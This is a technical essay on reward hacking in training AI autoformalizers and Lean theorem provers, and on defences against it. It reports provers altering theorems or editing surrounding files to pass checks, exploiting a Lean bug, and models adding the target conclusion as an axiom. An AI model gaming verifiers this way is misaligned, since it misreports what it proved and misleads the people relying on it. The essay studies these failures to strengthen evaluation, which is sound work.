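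### Rewarding statements that a prover can prove

Mathesis has a second training stage that favours such provable statements. After GRPO, Yu and colleagues had the autoformalizer write several translations of each problem, discarded those that failed the compiler or a semantic check, and gave the rest to a prover. They then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs consisting of a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. In this case the prover had proved $y_w$ and failed on $y_l$. DPO reduces

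$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$, here 0.1, controls how strongly the training holds the model to $\pi_0$. The loss falls as the proved translation becomes more likely relative to the unproved one.

This can correct real mistakes. In one Kimina translation, a sum ran over the wrong range of indices, which made the theorem false. It had no proof, so DPO would favour a correct version that the prover could prove.

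But the same preference works against faithful translations of hard problems. Suppose again that a prover proves a faithful translation 5% of the time and a weakened one 90% of the time. Only pairs with one success and one failure are useful for DPO. The weakened statement is the only one proved with probability $0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855$, and the faithful one with probability $0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$, so the weakened statement is preferred in 99.4% of the useful pairs. Only the semantic check can prevent this, and it has to catch the weakening before the statement reaches the prover.

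The published results don't settle which effect was larger. The second stage raised the share of translations that passed LeanScorer from 45% to 50% on Gaokao-Formal and from 69% to 79% on miniF2F. However, all four provers in the study proved more of the machine-translated Gaokao statements than of the human-written versions. The Mathesis prover, for example, proved 18.0% of the machine translations and 13.7% of the human ones. On miniF2F, no prover did better on the machine translations than on the human ones.

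Yu and colleagues give two possible reasons for the Gaokao result. The human versions spell out every condition, a style that may have been rare in the provers' training data, and LeanScorer may have passed some unfaithful translations. Either could explain the whole difference between 18.0% and 13.7%, which is about 21 of 488 problems. With six attempts per problem, the autoformalizer produced a passing translation for 71% of the problems, or about 346. In an earlier test, 6% of the translations LeanScorer passed were unfaithful. At that rate, about 21 of the 346 would be unfaithful too. Reading the statements that were proved only in their machine-translated form could settle the question, but Yu and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained model's output.

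Program verification has the same problem. *SpecRL* (2026) describes training a model to write formal specifications, which state what a program should do. A trivial specification is easy to verify and could receive a higher reward than a meaningful one that fails. The training therefore gives zero reward to specifications such as `ensures true` and `requires false`. An autoformalizer's reward could exclude conclusions of `True` in the same way, and Yu and colleagues removed translations ending in `: True` from their final proving tests. A rule about form would be much less effective at catching an extra hypothesis or swapped quantifiers.

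### Rewarding the model's own critique

*ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to check its own work. In a single output, the model writes a formal statement, then critiques and revises it until it finds no fault. The final statement receives a reward of 1 if it compiles and the judge model CriticLean-14B rates it consistent with the source. Each critique receives a reward of 1 if another model, Qwen3-235B, rates it accurate.

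A draft and the critique that follows it share one return, computed backwards from the end of the output:

$$G_t = \operatorname{clip}\big(r_t + \gamma\,G_{t+1},\ r_{\min},\ r_{\max}\big).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for critique $t$, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Without the limits, the total reward for a long series of accurate critiques could exceed the reward for a correct translation. Removing the limits lowered Qwen3-235B's acceptance rate for PutnamBench translations from 57.3% to 48.9%.

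The limits leave another possible exploit. A bad draft followed by an accurate critique earns the same maximum return as a good draft. The model could therefore write drafts with obvious faults, which are easier to criticize accurately, and correct them later. Its outputs grew from about 2,300 to 4,800 tokens during training, which Chen and colleagues interpret as more thorough self-examination. Padding with bad drafts would also lengthen the outputs. Checking whether first drafts became worse during training would help distinguish the two explanations.

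The final translations have better independent evidence than FormaRL's. Human reviewers rated the 8-billion-parameter model's translations of the miniF2F and ProofNet test problems. The table gives the share accepted by the reviewers and by the two judges used in training:

| | Human reviewers | Qwen3-235B | CriticLean-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 86.1% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| ProofNet | 69.4% | 65.6% | 69.4% |

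CriticLean, which supplied the reward for the final statements, gave a total 6 points above the human total on miniF2F and equal to it on ProofNet. Large-scale reward hacking is therefore unlikely on these two benchmarks, although matching totals can hide wrong acceptances offset by wrong rejections.

Reinforcement learning also made the least difference on these benchmarks. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, it added 2.5 points on miniF2F and 3.3 on ProofNet, compared with 7.9 on PutnamBench and 16.7 on AIME 2025, a set of 30 contest problems. The human review didn't cover PutnamBench or AIME 2025. Chen and colleagues present CriticLean's scores as independent confirmation of their results, but CriticLean had supplied the reward for the final statements.

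During 400 steps of training, the average reward rose from 0.30 to 0.47, and Qwen3-235B's acceptance rate on PutnamBench rose from 47% to 57%. Humans rated only the finished model's translations, so their ratings can't show whether faithfulness improved as the reward rose. The judge's accuracy might well change during training, because the translations it scores change. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that judges trained on the outputs of older autoformalizers are less accurate on those of newer ones, and each reinforcement learning update produces a slightly newer autoformalizer.

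### Rewarding equivalence with a reference

A proof of equivalence can replace the judge if every training problem has a reference translation. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 when a translation passed a strict form of BEq, which allows only a single `exact?` search in each direction.

This reward rules out the simplest exploits. An output of `False` implies every reference, but a true reference does not imply `False`. An output of `True` follows from any reference, but deriving the reference from `True` means proving the reference outright. The test rarely counts two unrelated theorems as equivalent, because `exact?` finds only very short proofs and the proof must use the statement it starts from.

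But BEq often rejects faithful translations that differ from the reference in form, so a model can raise its reward by learning to imitate the references' form. Over 450 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's reward rose from 0.232 to 0.347. Its average BEq score on three separate benchmarks rose from 0.258 to 0.303, so some of the improvement carried over to new problems. Because BEq was used for both the reward and the benchmark scores, we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from translations becoming faithful and how much came from faithful translations becoming easier for `exact?` to match.

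Wu and colleagues also report a measurement that doesn't use BEq. They translated 10,000 problems with their model and with Kimina-Autoformalizer, then gave both sets of translations to the same prover. It proved 4,940 statements from their model and 4,549 from Kimina. The higher count could mean that their model produced fewer false translations or more weakened ones. A reward for equivalence gives no particular advantage to weakened statements, so the first explanation is more likely here than it would be for Mathesis. The count alone can't confirm it.

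An equivalence reward also reproduces any errors in the references. If a reference is wrong, a translation that repeats the mistake earns 1 and a faithful one earns 0. Chen and colleagues had experts examine human-written formal statements and found errors of meaning in 16.4% of those in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet. StepFun-Formalizer's training data included problems from both benchmarks, although most of it came from another collection. Huang and colleagues used statements from the same two benchmarks as examples of correct translations when they measured FormaRL's judges, so some of the judges' apparent false rejections may have been right.

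## Provers that change the statement or learn from wrong ones

An autoformalizer's reward usually comes from a judge, which can be wrong. A prover's reward comes from Lean accepting a proof, which looks much safer. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) call such rewards "perfectly accurate" and free of reward hacking in *FormalRewardBench*. This is fair to say of the kernel as long as the prover cannot change what the kernel checks. Even then, an accepted proof doesn't show that the statement was worth proving.

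### Proving an easier theorem than the one supplied

Many current provers write a complete Lean file, including both the theorem statement and its proof. A prover asked to prove the square-root inequality can add the hypothesis `a = b` to the theorem and prove that version instead. Lean will accept the file, and the prover receives the reward unless the training program compares the theorem in the file with the one it supplied.

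*GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often provers do this. It trains two models, a fuser and a prover, against each other. The fuser combines two informal problems into a harder one, which Kimina-Autoformalizer translates into Lean. The translation only has to compile. The prover receives both the informal and Lean versions and makes 16 attempts at a proof. Each training step uses 1,024 new problems.

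When nothing discouraged the prover from changing theorems, it did so more and more. The table gives the share of theorems that it altered in at least one of the 16 attempts:

| Training step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems altered at least once | 42.94% | 48.18% | 60.42% | 71.82% | 74.11% |

The rate for a single attempt is much lower. If every attempt were equally likely to alter its theorem, independently of the others, this rate would have risen from 3.4% to 8.1%. It would be higher if the prover mostly altered the same few theorems.

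Harder problems alone don't explain the rise to 74%. The fuser learns to write harder problems as training goes on, and a prover may change a theorem more often when it can't prove it. But problems also got harder in the full version of GAR, which penalises changes, and the share there stayed below 40%.

The penalty applies to both models. Let $p$ be the share of the 16 attempts that succeed and $m$ the share that alter the theorem. The fuser earns

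$$(1-p)(1-m)\quad\text{if } p>0,\qquad 0\quad\text{if } p=0,$$

so it does best with problems that are hard but solvable and that don't lead the prover to change them. The prover earns 1 for a proof of the original theorem and 0.5 for a proof of an altered one.

A prover can still gain by changing the statement even if doing so halves its reward. Suppose it succeeds on the original theorem in 5% of attempts and on an easier version in 90%. Its expected reward is 0.05 for trying the original and 0.45 for trying the easier version. The penalty removes the incentive only when the prover succeeds on the original at least half as often as on the altered version.

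GRPO weakens the penalty further on the hardest problems. As with partial credit in Mathesis, the only success in a group gets the same advantage whatever the size of its reward, so a lone proof of an altered theorem counts as much as a lone proof of the original. The penalty has an effect only in groups where some attempts proved the original theorem. In a group with four proofs of the original, four of altered versions and eight failures, the advantages are about 1.5, 0.3 and −0.9, so training still slightly reinforces the alterations.

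Wang and colleagues chose a mild penalty for changing the theorem because they feared that a ban would suppress the prover's ability to correct itself. They describe the changes as simplifications, but some may have repaired a bad translation, since the prover also sees the informal problem and no one had checked that the formal translations kept its meaning. The final tests counted any altered theorem as a failure, so the gain on miniF2F, from 77.87% to 80.33%, didn't come from proving easier versions of the theorems.

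### Leaving the theorem alone and changing the file around it

Comparing the theorem's text with the original stops this kind of substitution, but other code in the file can still change what the theorem means, as the definition of `AttainsMax` did. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports a training run in which a prover exploited the rest of the file.

The training program checked that the file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged. It let the model edit the surrounding material because a prover needs to add imports and auxiliary lemmas. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the share of accepted proofs rose sharply. The LongCat team found that the model had learned several ways to edit the surrounding material so that files were accepted without proving the theorem as intended.

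The team wrote a parser that turns a Lean file into a tree of its parts and looks for such material. They added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. They then gave 1,024 training problems to a model from the original run and to one from the repaired run, and applied the checks one after another:

| Proofs that pass | Original run, step 100 | Repaired run, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
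| Compiler | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Compiler and same theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Both, and check of the whole file | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Most of the first model's accepted proofs (713 of 999, or 71%) failed the new check, although the model had almost solved its training set by the old checks. It also produced far fewer legitimate proofs than the repaired model, so the cheating replaced real proving.

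The repair was incomplete. Of the repaired model's 702 proofs that passed the old checks, 203 (29%) failed the new one. Some of these failures may reflect a habit left over from the first 80 steps, since the model had probably begun to cheat before the jump became obvious. The count of the remaining 499 also depends on the parser, because any trick it misses still counts as a proof.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, another open prover, benefited from a bug in Lean. The bug, fixed in Lean 4.20.0, could make Lean report success for a theorem that had never reached the kernel. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) found that at least three of the prover's claimed solutions relied on the bug.

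Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, later checked which axioms each of the prover's accepted PutnamBench proofs relied on. The check removed 4 proofs when the prover made 32 independent attempts per problem, and 8 when it made 128. When the prover used a tree search instead, the check removed 11 and 19, respectively. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the difference to the search. More attempts give a rare false success more chances to occur, as they do with a lenient judge.

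In all these cases, the fault was in the software around the kernel. Replacing the kernel with a learned judge of proofs would be worse. Ulusan and colleagues showed models pairs of proofs, one valid and one invalid, in both orders, and counted an answer as right only if the model chose the valid proof both times. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 59.8%. The best specialised prover scored 24.4%, about the rate expected from random guessing.

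### Models that were free to report failure

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for the same behaviour and found little of it. They gave 303 logic problems in everyday English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each problem states some premises and a conclusion, and the model had to write the premises as Lean axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then prove or refute the theorem. A model could have forced a proof by inventing a convenient axiom.

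In the main experiment, each model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together. Kim and colleagues defined gaming as an unfaithful formalization that allows a proof that a faithful one would not. To tempt the models to game, they asked separately for a proof that the conclusion was true and a proof that it was false. At most one request should succeed. The models mostly reported failure when they could not prove the requested conclusion. When free to choose their answer, they answered "uncertain" in 27% to 43% of cases, and 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right.

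Kim and colleagues then added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. With the hint, 35% of the wrong answers had unfaithful formalizations, compared with 16% without it. These percentages are based on only 29 unfaithful cases. The rate among right answers is more uncertain, since an unfaithful formalization can also lead to a correct verdict. They used a language model to look for such cases, but it missed some errors that they found themselves.

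A second experiment separated translation from proof. The model first wrote the axioms and theorem, and a second prompt asked it to supply the proof without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs (12%). In more than half of those runs, the new axiom was the conclusion it was supposed to prove. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not others, the runs with added axioms took more attempts on average (2.06 against 1.31), which suggests that it usually first tried to prove the theorem without adding axioms.

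DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, but it sometimes made the proof easy during translation. In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to be tested is that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. The premises don't spell out the step from the place to the event. DeepSeek-R1 gave the premise the same translation as the conclusion, after writing in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The language-model judge did not flag this. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain".

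These results don't conflict with GAR or LongCat-Flash-Prover, because the settings differ. Nobody trained GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1 on the outcome of these problems, and an honest report of failure was an acceptable answer. In the two training runs, a failed proof received no reward, and every accepted file made similar files more likely. Kim and colleagues measured what models do before this kind of training. An alteration that occurs in 12% of runs is common enough for reinforcement learning to amplify quickly if the reward doesn't exclude it.

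### How wrong statements become a third of the lessons

A prover that never alters a statement can still learn from statements that were wrong from the start. Suppose an autoformalizer supplies 1,000 statements, of which 800 are faithful, 100 are weakened and 100 are false. The prover proves 20% of the faithful statements and 80% of the weakened ones:

| | Statements | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 800 | 160 |
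| Weakened | 100 | 80 |
| False | 100 | 0 |

A fifth of all the statements are wrong, compared with a third of the proved ones (80 of 240). Requiring a proof removed every false statement but still raised the share of wrong ones, because weakened statements were four times as likely as correct ones to be proved.

The outcome depends on how hard the faithful statements are for the prover:

| Faithful proved | Weakened proved | Wrong share of proved statements |
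|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 83% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% |
| 60% | 95% | 17% |
| 100% | 100% | 11% |

Given the same statements, a stronger prover therefore ends up with a smaller share of weakened ones among those it proves. In expert iteration, the prover mostly proves the weakened statements early. Going from the second row to the third adds 320 faithful statements and only 15 weakened ones. Problems at the edge of the prover's ability are more like the first row, and most of the proofs it finds for them may be of the wrong theorem.

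The training method can limit the harm from weakened statements. Under GRPO, the prover already learns nothing from statements that it proves on every attempt, and GAR also discards those that it proves in more than half of its 16 attempts. If the prover's success rates of 80% on weakened statements and 20% on faithful ones applied to each attempt, this rule and the requirement of at least one success would keep fewer than 1% of the weakened statements and 97% of the faithful ones. But the rule only filters out easy statements, so a weakened statement that the prover proves 30% of the time would almost always stay.

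### What a proof of the wrong theorem can teach

However, a prover can still learn from a mistranslated statement, just as a student can learn integration from a misprinted exercise if the integral can be done. A prover's task is to prove the formal statement it is given, so a statement paired with a proof the kernel accepts is a correct example of that task, even if the statement doesn't match its informal source.

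The reply also covers false statements if the prover tries to refute them. *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) reports that at least 20% of its machine-translated statements were incorrect even after filtering for quality. Repeated attempts to prove them would have wasted a great deal of computing time. The system therefore searched for a proof of each statement and a proof of its negation at the same time, and it trained on whichever it found. Buzzard's mistaken version of Fermat's Last Theorem then gives a usable example, because its negation amounts to

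```
example : ∃ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 ∧ a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n :=
  ⟨0, 0, 0, 3, by norm_num⟩
```

In the collection of 1,000 statements, refuting half of the false ones would add 50 correct examples to the 240. A refutation also shows that either the translation or the source is wrong, so the developer can set the statement aside. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites more recent work that trains a model directly to refute false statements, with a reward for counterexamples that Lean has verified.

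AlphaProof is the strongest support for the reply. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry system had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Nature Asia (2025), AlphaProof's training data came from automatically formalizing 80 million statements. For especially hard problems, *DeepMind’s latest* describes a further stage in which AlphaProof generates many variants of the problem, some only loosely related to it, and tries to prove or disprove each one. These variants have no informal source to misstate, but they are still useful practice.

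For a prover that will receive carefully written formal statements, an unfaithful training statement does little harm if proving it takes real mathematical work. This argument is weaker when the error itself makes the statement easy to prove, as in the translation that assumed $3^x = 5$ for a natural number $x$. Training on enough statements like this would teach a prover to look for contradictory hypotheses first. Similarly, theorems that hold only because natural-number subtraction stops at 0 would teach it to exploit that convention. These are valid methods of proof, but they seldom help to prove a faithful statement.

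Trying to refute every statement doesn't catch weakened or vacuous ones, because they are true, and their easy proofs go into the training data. Refutations of mistranslations can also be shallow. For example, a prover can refute Buzzard's statement by trying 0, without knowing any number theory.

The reply also relies on the assumption that the prover receives only the formal statement. The provers in GAR and LongCat-Flash-Prover receive the informal problem as well, so an unfaithful example pairs a problem with a proof of something else. The prover might learn to ignore the informal text, or to accept a loose match between the two versions. LongCat-Flash-Prover uses one model for translating and proving, so a tolerance for loose matches learned in one task could carry over to the other. Neither paper tests for these effects.

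Finally, a valid proof of the wrong theorem is no use to someone who wanted the original one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, the commercial system mentioned earlier, proved the formal version of Problem 124 in a database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The proof did not answer Erdős's question, but it exposed the mistake. A surprisingly easy proof of a supposedly hard problem is therefore a good reason to reread the statement.

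### Benchmarks with statements nobody can prove

Developers choose between provers by their scores on benchmarks, which also contain wrong statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Including corrected versions and ports to newer releases of Lean, the audit covered 13 variants with about 10,000 problems. Their programs look for known hazards, such as division by an expression that could be zero, and issue a warning if they fail to prove that the hazard cannot arise.

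The audit produced 4,833 warnings of possible errors. On ProverBench, a language model that read the surrounding code dismissed 35% of the warnings without dismissing any confirmed defect. The programs mechanically confirmed 398 findings, for example by finding a counterexample, proving that the hypotheses conflict, or detecting an axiom in the problem file. Half of these are ProverBench axioms, which can let a prover cite what it should prove. The total counts some problems several times because variants of a benchmark share most of their statements.

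Confirmed defects are rare outside ProverBench. The programs certified 141 defects among FormalMath's 5,560 problems (2.5% if each affects a different problem) and 5 among ProofNet's 371. For miniF2F, the count ranges from 0 to 13 depending on the variant, and papers often don't identify the variant used.

These counts are far below the true number of unfaithful statements. ReForm's experts found a 38.5% error rate in ProofNet, about 29 times the share with a certified defect. Without knowing the source, a program can confirm that a statement is false or vacuous, but it cannot recognise a weakened statement, because nothing is wrong with the statement by itself.

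One FormalMath problem shows how a defect in the formal statement lowers scores. The answer to the original problem is that every number of the form $a^2+1$ also has the form $b^2-4b+5$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive integers. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction gives 0 instead of a negative result, so $b^2-4b$ is 0 whenever $b$ is at most 4. The smallest value of $b^2-4b+5$ is then 5, but $a^2+1$ can equal 2, so the claim is false and no prover can prove it.

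An early CombiBench problem had the opposite defect. It concerns an infinite word `W` whose shortest repeating pattern has length `N`. The translation expressed this with the hypothesis

```
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

which says that `W` does not repeat with any period smaller than `N`. But the values of `N'` include 0, and shifting a word by 0 places never changes it. The hypothesis is therefore impossible, and a short proof by contradiction solved an olympiad problem about combinatorics. CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected it.

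To test how much unprovable statements lower scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 of them from four benchmarks and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals but solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions, respectively. To test whether weakened statements raise scores, they compared ProofNet with ProofNet#, a human-corrected version. Repairing ProofNet's weakened statements lowered the pass rates of the provers they tested, though they give no figures.

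Impossible statements barely lower a weak prover's score. If 5 of ProofNet's 371 statements are impossible, a prover that solves a quarter of the others loses about a third of a percentage point. They matter more near the top of the scale, where one impossible statement limits the score on miniF2F's 244 test problems to 99.6%. Small differences between provers, such as GAR's six-problem improvement on miniF2F, are also fragile.

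Weakened statements can change how provers rank as well as raise their scores. For example, a benchmark might contain 180 faithful statements and 20 weakened ones. One prover solves 54 faithful and 16 weakened statements, for a total of 70. A second prover, whose training data contained many weakened statements, solves 52 and 19, for a total of 71. The second prover ranks first although it is worse at the problems the benchmark was meant to contain. If the developer then builds the next prover from the second one, the benchmark's errors will have influenced what the new prover is good at.

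Before testing their prover, the LongCat team checked the official benchmark statements and used their own model's translations to replace those they found inconsistent. This probably removed real errors, but it also means that the model was tested partly on statements it had translated itself, while many of the rival scores in the paper's tables come from outside reports.

### An audit of published proofs

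In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu rechecked published miniF2F proofs, 438 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 by Kimina-Prover-72B. None contained a `sorry` or relied on an unexpected axiom. Under a stricter rule that trusts only the kernel, all of DeepSeek's proofs and 186 of Kimina's still passed. The other 11 used a tactic that relies on Lean's compiler to carry out a calculation, so they are less certain than the rest but not necessarily wrong.

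Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a miniF2F solution among those that exploited the Lean bug, so the result for DeepSeek is better than expected from the bug's history. The two groups may have examined different sets of proofs.

The statements fared worse than the proofs. An automatic comparison of the informal and formal versions rated 15.2% of the DeepSeek test items as misaligned, within 1.2 percentage points of the rate ReForm's experts found in miniF2F. The agreement is encouraging but limited, because the comparison measures only the similarity of the two texts, and two methods can flag different statements at the same rate.

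The audit had no proofs to check for the third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, because the files released as its miniF2F proofs contain the benchmark's statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

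## Which defences hold, and under what pressure

Developers can protect a formalization score by combining checks, auditing results with a second score that training never uses, making the score insensitive to wording, or having people fix the statements. All of these reduce an autoformalizer's ordinary mistakes, but their effectiveness varies more once a system searches or trains for errors the score misses.

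### Several checks at once

Suppose two checks each accept 10% of unfaithful translations. If their mistakes are independent, both accept only 1%. If they make the same mistakes, both accept 10% and the second check adds nothing. In general, when each check has a false acceptance rate of $m$ and their mistakes have correlation $\rho$, the share that both accept is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m),$$

or 5.5% for $\rho = 0.5$.

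FormaRL is the best evidence for combining different kinds of checks, because its compiler and judge each blocked the exploit that got past the other. Two language models are more likely to miss the same errors. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, an expert found three unfaithful translations, and both judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had accepted all three. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected only two of the 72 audited translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and both were faithful. A second judge that independently caught 80% of errors would miss all three less than 1% of the time.

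A third model, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the two judges on 89.2% of the same agent's translations. This shows that the judges are consistent, but they could still miss the same errors. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that errors are correlated across language models, and they don't count agreement between judges as independent confirmation.

Search makes it more important that the two checks miss different errors. If an autoformalizer makes eight independent wrong attempts at a problem, the chance that at least one passes both checks is 8% when each attempt has a 1% chance of doing so, and 36% when each has a 5.5% chance. Reinforcement learning can turn a rare mistranslation that passes both checks into the usual output. A second check therefore makes exploits rarer at the start of training, which helps most in short runs. It also increases the number of faithful translations that are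 rejected, and in a repair loop those false rejections can let extra errors through.

The most useful addition is a check that fails in different ways from the judge, such as having a prover try to derive a contradiction from a theorem's hypotheses. This would expose the vacuous theorem that FormaRL's trained model wrote about holomorphic functions, even if the judge accepted it. But it would miss an extra hypothesis that can be true, such as `a = b` in the square-root inequality. Without a reference translation, the judge remains the main protection against weakened statements.

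### A score kept out of training

A developer can keep one judge, or a group of human readers, out of the training loop and stop training when their verdicts diverge from the training score. A KL penalty slows this divergence but doesn't detect it.

AIProver gives an encouraging example with automatic scores. Ganesh trained its model on a reward that includes a proof of equivalence with a reference, using an extended version of BEq+. The final evaluation used a different test on new problems. Two frontier models each compared the Lean code with a version in Mizar, another formal language, and compared a back-translation with the source. A translation had to pass all four comparisons. (For 71 of the 771 problems, which came from a textbook, there was no Mizar version.)

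After an automated search had improved the software around the model, but before the model itself was trained, 84.4% of problems had a compiling translation within four attempts and 28.7% had a correct one. With training added, these figures rose to 94.8% and 39.0%, so the share of compiling problems with a correct translation rose from 34% to 41%. A system that was only learning to exploit BEq+ would probably not improve on the separate test. However, training included a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement.

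Human audits are harder to do at the necessary scale. *FormalEvolve* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for varied translations that a judge accepts. In a manual audit of 50 ProofNet problems, 42 of its translations were faithful, compared with 43 for each of two simpler methods. This rules out a collapse in faithfulness, but the difference has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points if we treat the samples as independent.

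To see what a more sensitive audit would require, suppose 95% of the translations that the training judge accepts are faithful at the start. The developer wants to notice if this share falls to 90%, which means that the judge's approval has become five points less reliable. The developer has people read $n$ accepted translations at the start and $n$ new ones later. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm,

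$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.95\times0.05 + 0.90\times0.10\big)}{0.05^2} \approx 430.$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Less favourable conditions need larger samples:

| Condition | Translations to read each time |
|---|---|
| Faithful share falls from 95% to 90% | 430 |
| Same fall, but readers miss a quarter of the errors | 590 |
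| Same fall, with ten checks during training and a 5% overall risk of false alarm | 730 |
| Faithful share falls from 75% to 70% | 1,250 |

The initial check and ten later ones would take about 8,000 readings. An expert needs a minute for each contest problem, so the total would be 134 hours. A large laboratory could manage this, but 8,000 readings is far more than the 100 translations per model in FormaRL's review. Statements from research papers would take much longer.

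A second language-model judge can score thousands of translations cheaply, but it may have learned to overlook the same errors as the training judge. If it accepts 90% of the new errors that the training judge accepts, a five-point rise in those errors widens the gap between their scores by only half a point. Detecting a half-point gap takes roughly a hundred times as many translations as detecting a five-point gap, and a harmless change in the autoformalizer's style could produce a gap of the same size.

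An existing set of labelled translations can't replace fresh readings either. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* provides 3,752 translations with human labels. Of these, 2,610 are unfaithful, which is enough to measure a false acceptance rate near 10% to within about 1.2 points. But the translations come from older models, so the measurement gives little information about errors that a newly trained autoformalizer has learned to make.

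The audit also loses some of its value if the developer uses it to choose a model. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, with 90% of their accepted translations faithful, and people read 430 from each. The version with the best result will look about 2.7 percentage points better than it is. Reading a new sample from the chosen version removes this bias.

### Scores that ignore the wording

A score should not change when a translation changes only in form. In *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, Nikolaou (2026) argues the same about measures of how different two proofs are. A developer might use such a measure to reward a prover for finding new arguments. If renaming variables or moving a step into a separate lemma changes the measure, the prover can earn the reward without finding a new argument.

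Nikolaou defined 19 measures and tested them against ten properties, including insensitivity to renaming and to how finely a proof divides its steps. No measure had all ten. One simple measure, which counts the edits needed to turn one proof into another, gave a similarity of 0.512 between Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes and the same proof rearranged around a lemma. It gave 0.514 between Euclid's proof and Furstenberg's, which uses topology. A prover rewarded for novelty under this measure would gain about as much from rearranging Euclid's proof as from discovering Furstenberg's.

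Nikolaou requires a measure to separate different arguments as well as ignore changes of form. Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so a measure based on this equality ignores every change of form but also gives every pair of such proofs a distance of zero. The paper describes its ten properties as the conditions under which a measure is safe to optimise, but its evidence does not show this. It tests the measures on existing proofs of a few theorems without training a prover against them, and it recommends using several measures together because no single one is safe.

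The idea also applies to formalization scores. If a developer rewrites a translation without changing its meaning, for example by renaming variables, reordering hypotheses or replacing `Even n` with `n % 2 = 0`, the score should stay the same. If the developer changes the meaning, for example by swapping quantifiers, the score should fall. Compile rate usually passes the first test but fails the second. BLEU fails both, as its scores for the extreme value theorem showed.

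The rewrites have to be small ones, because a score that ignored every provable equivalence would give all theorems the same value.

Language-model judges can fail even the simplest version of this test. Zhang and colleagues found ten problems for which GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected another model's essentially identical one. Lean proved the two statements equivalent in nine of the ten cases. In one case the texts were identical, but GPT-5.2 scored one 10 and the other 2.

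Judging several rewordings and taking a majority vote would reduce errors like these. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 20% of unfaithful translations and wrongly rejects 10% of faithful ones, and its mistakes on different wordings are independent. Using five wordings lowers these rates to 5.8% and 0.9%, but requires five times as many judgements. An optimiser can then gain much less from lucky wording. But voting doesn't remove errors that the judge misses in every wording, such as those involving an unfamiliar library convention, and training would then reinforce those errors.

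### Statements that the optimiser cannot change

The strongest protection is to finalize the statement before the prover starts. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal et al., 2026) did this for 341 problems from 24 advanced mathematical sources. Experts with at least PhD-level training wrote the Lean statements and supporting definitions. Another expert reviewed each formalization, as did the research team with help from frontier models.

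A prover works on a copy of the problem's files and may add its own definitions and lemmas. The grading program then puts only the prover's solution files into a fresh copy of the problem and runs comparator, which also checks that the supplied definitions are unchanged and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. A second, independently written kernel rechecks accepted proofs. This procedure stops the prover from changing a theorem directly or changing its meaning by altering definitions. Arnal and colleagues consider it necessary because many frontier models have "a tendency to cheat".

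When the statement stays fixed, longer searches don't make false successes more likely. The nine models in the study had budgets of up to $200 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved 281 of the 341 problems. The grading would still not catch a mistake by the experts.

The experts sometimes had to choose between translating the source literally and correcting it. One textbook's formula lacked two factors of ½. The Lean statement includes them, and Arnal and colleagues document the change.

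Running the nine models cost about $125,600, but expert time is the larger obstacle for training. At an hour per statement, the 1.64 million statements in Goedel-Prover's collection would take an expert about 800 working years. Because people write the statements, AutoformBench measures proving but not how well a model translates.

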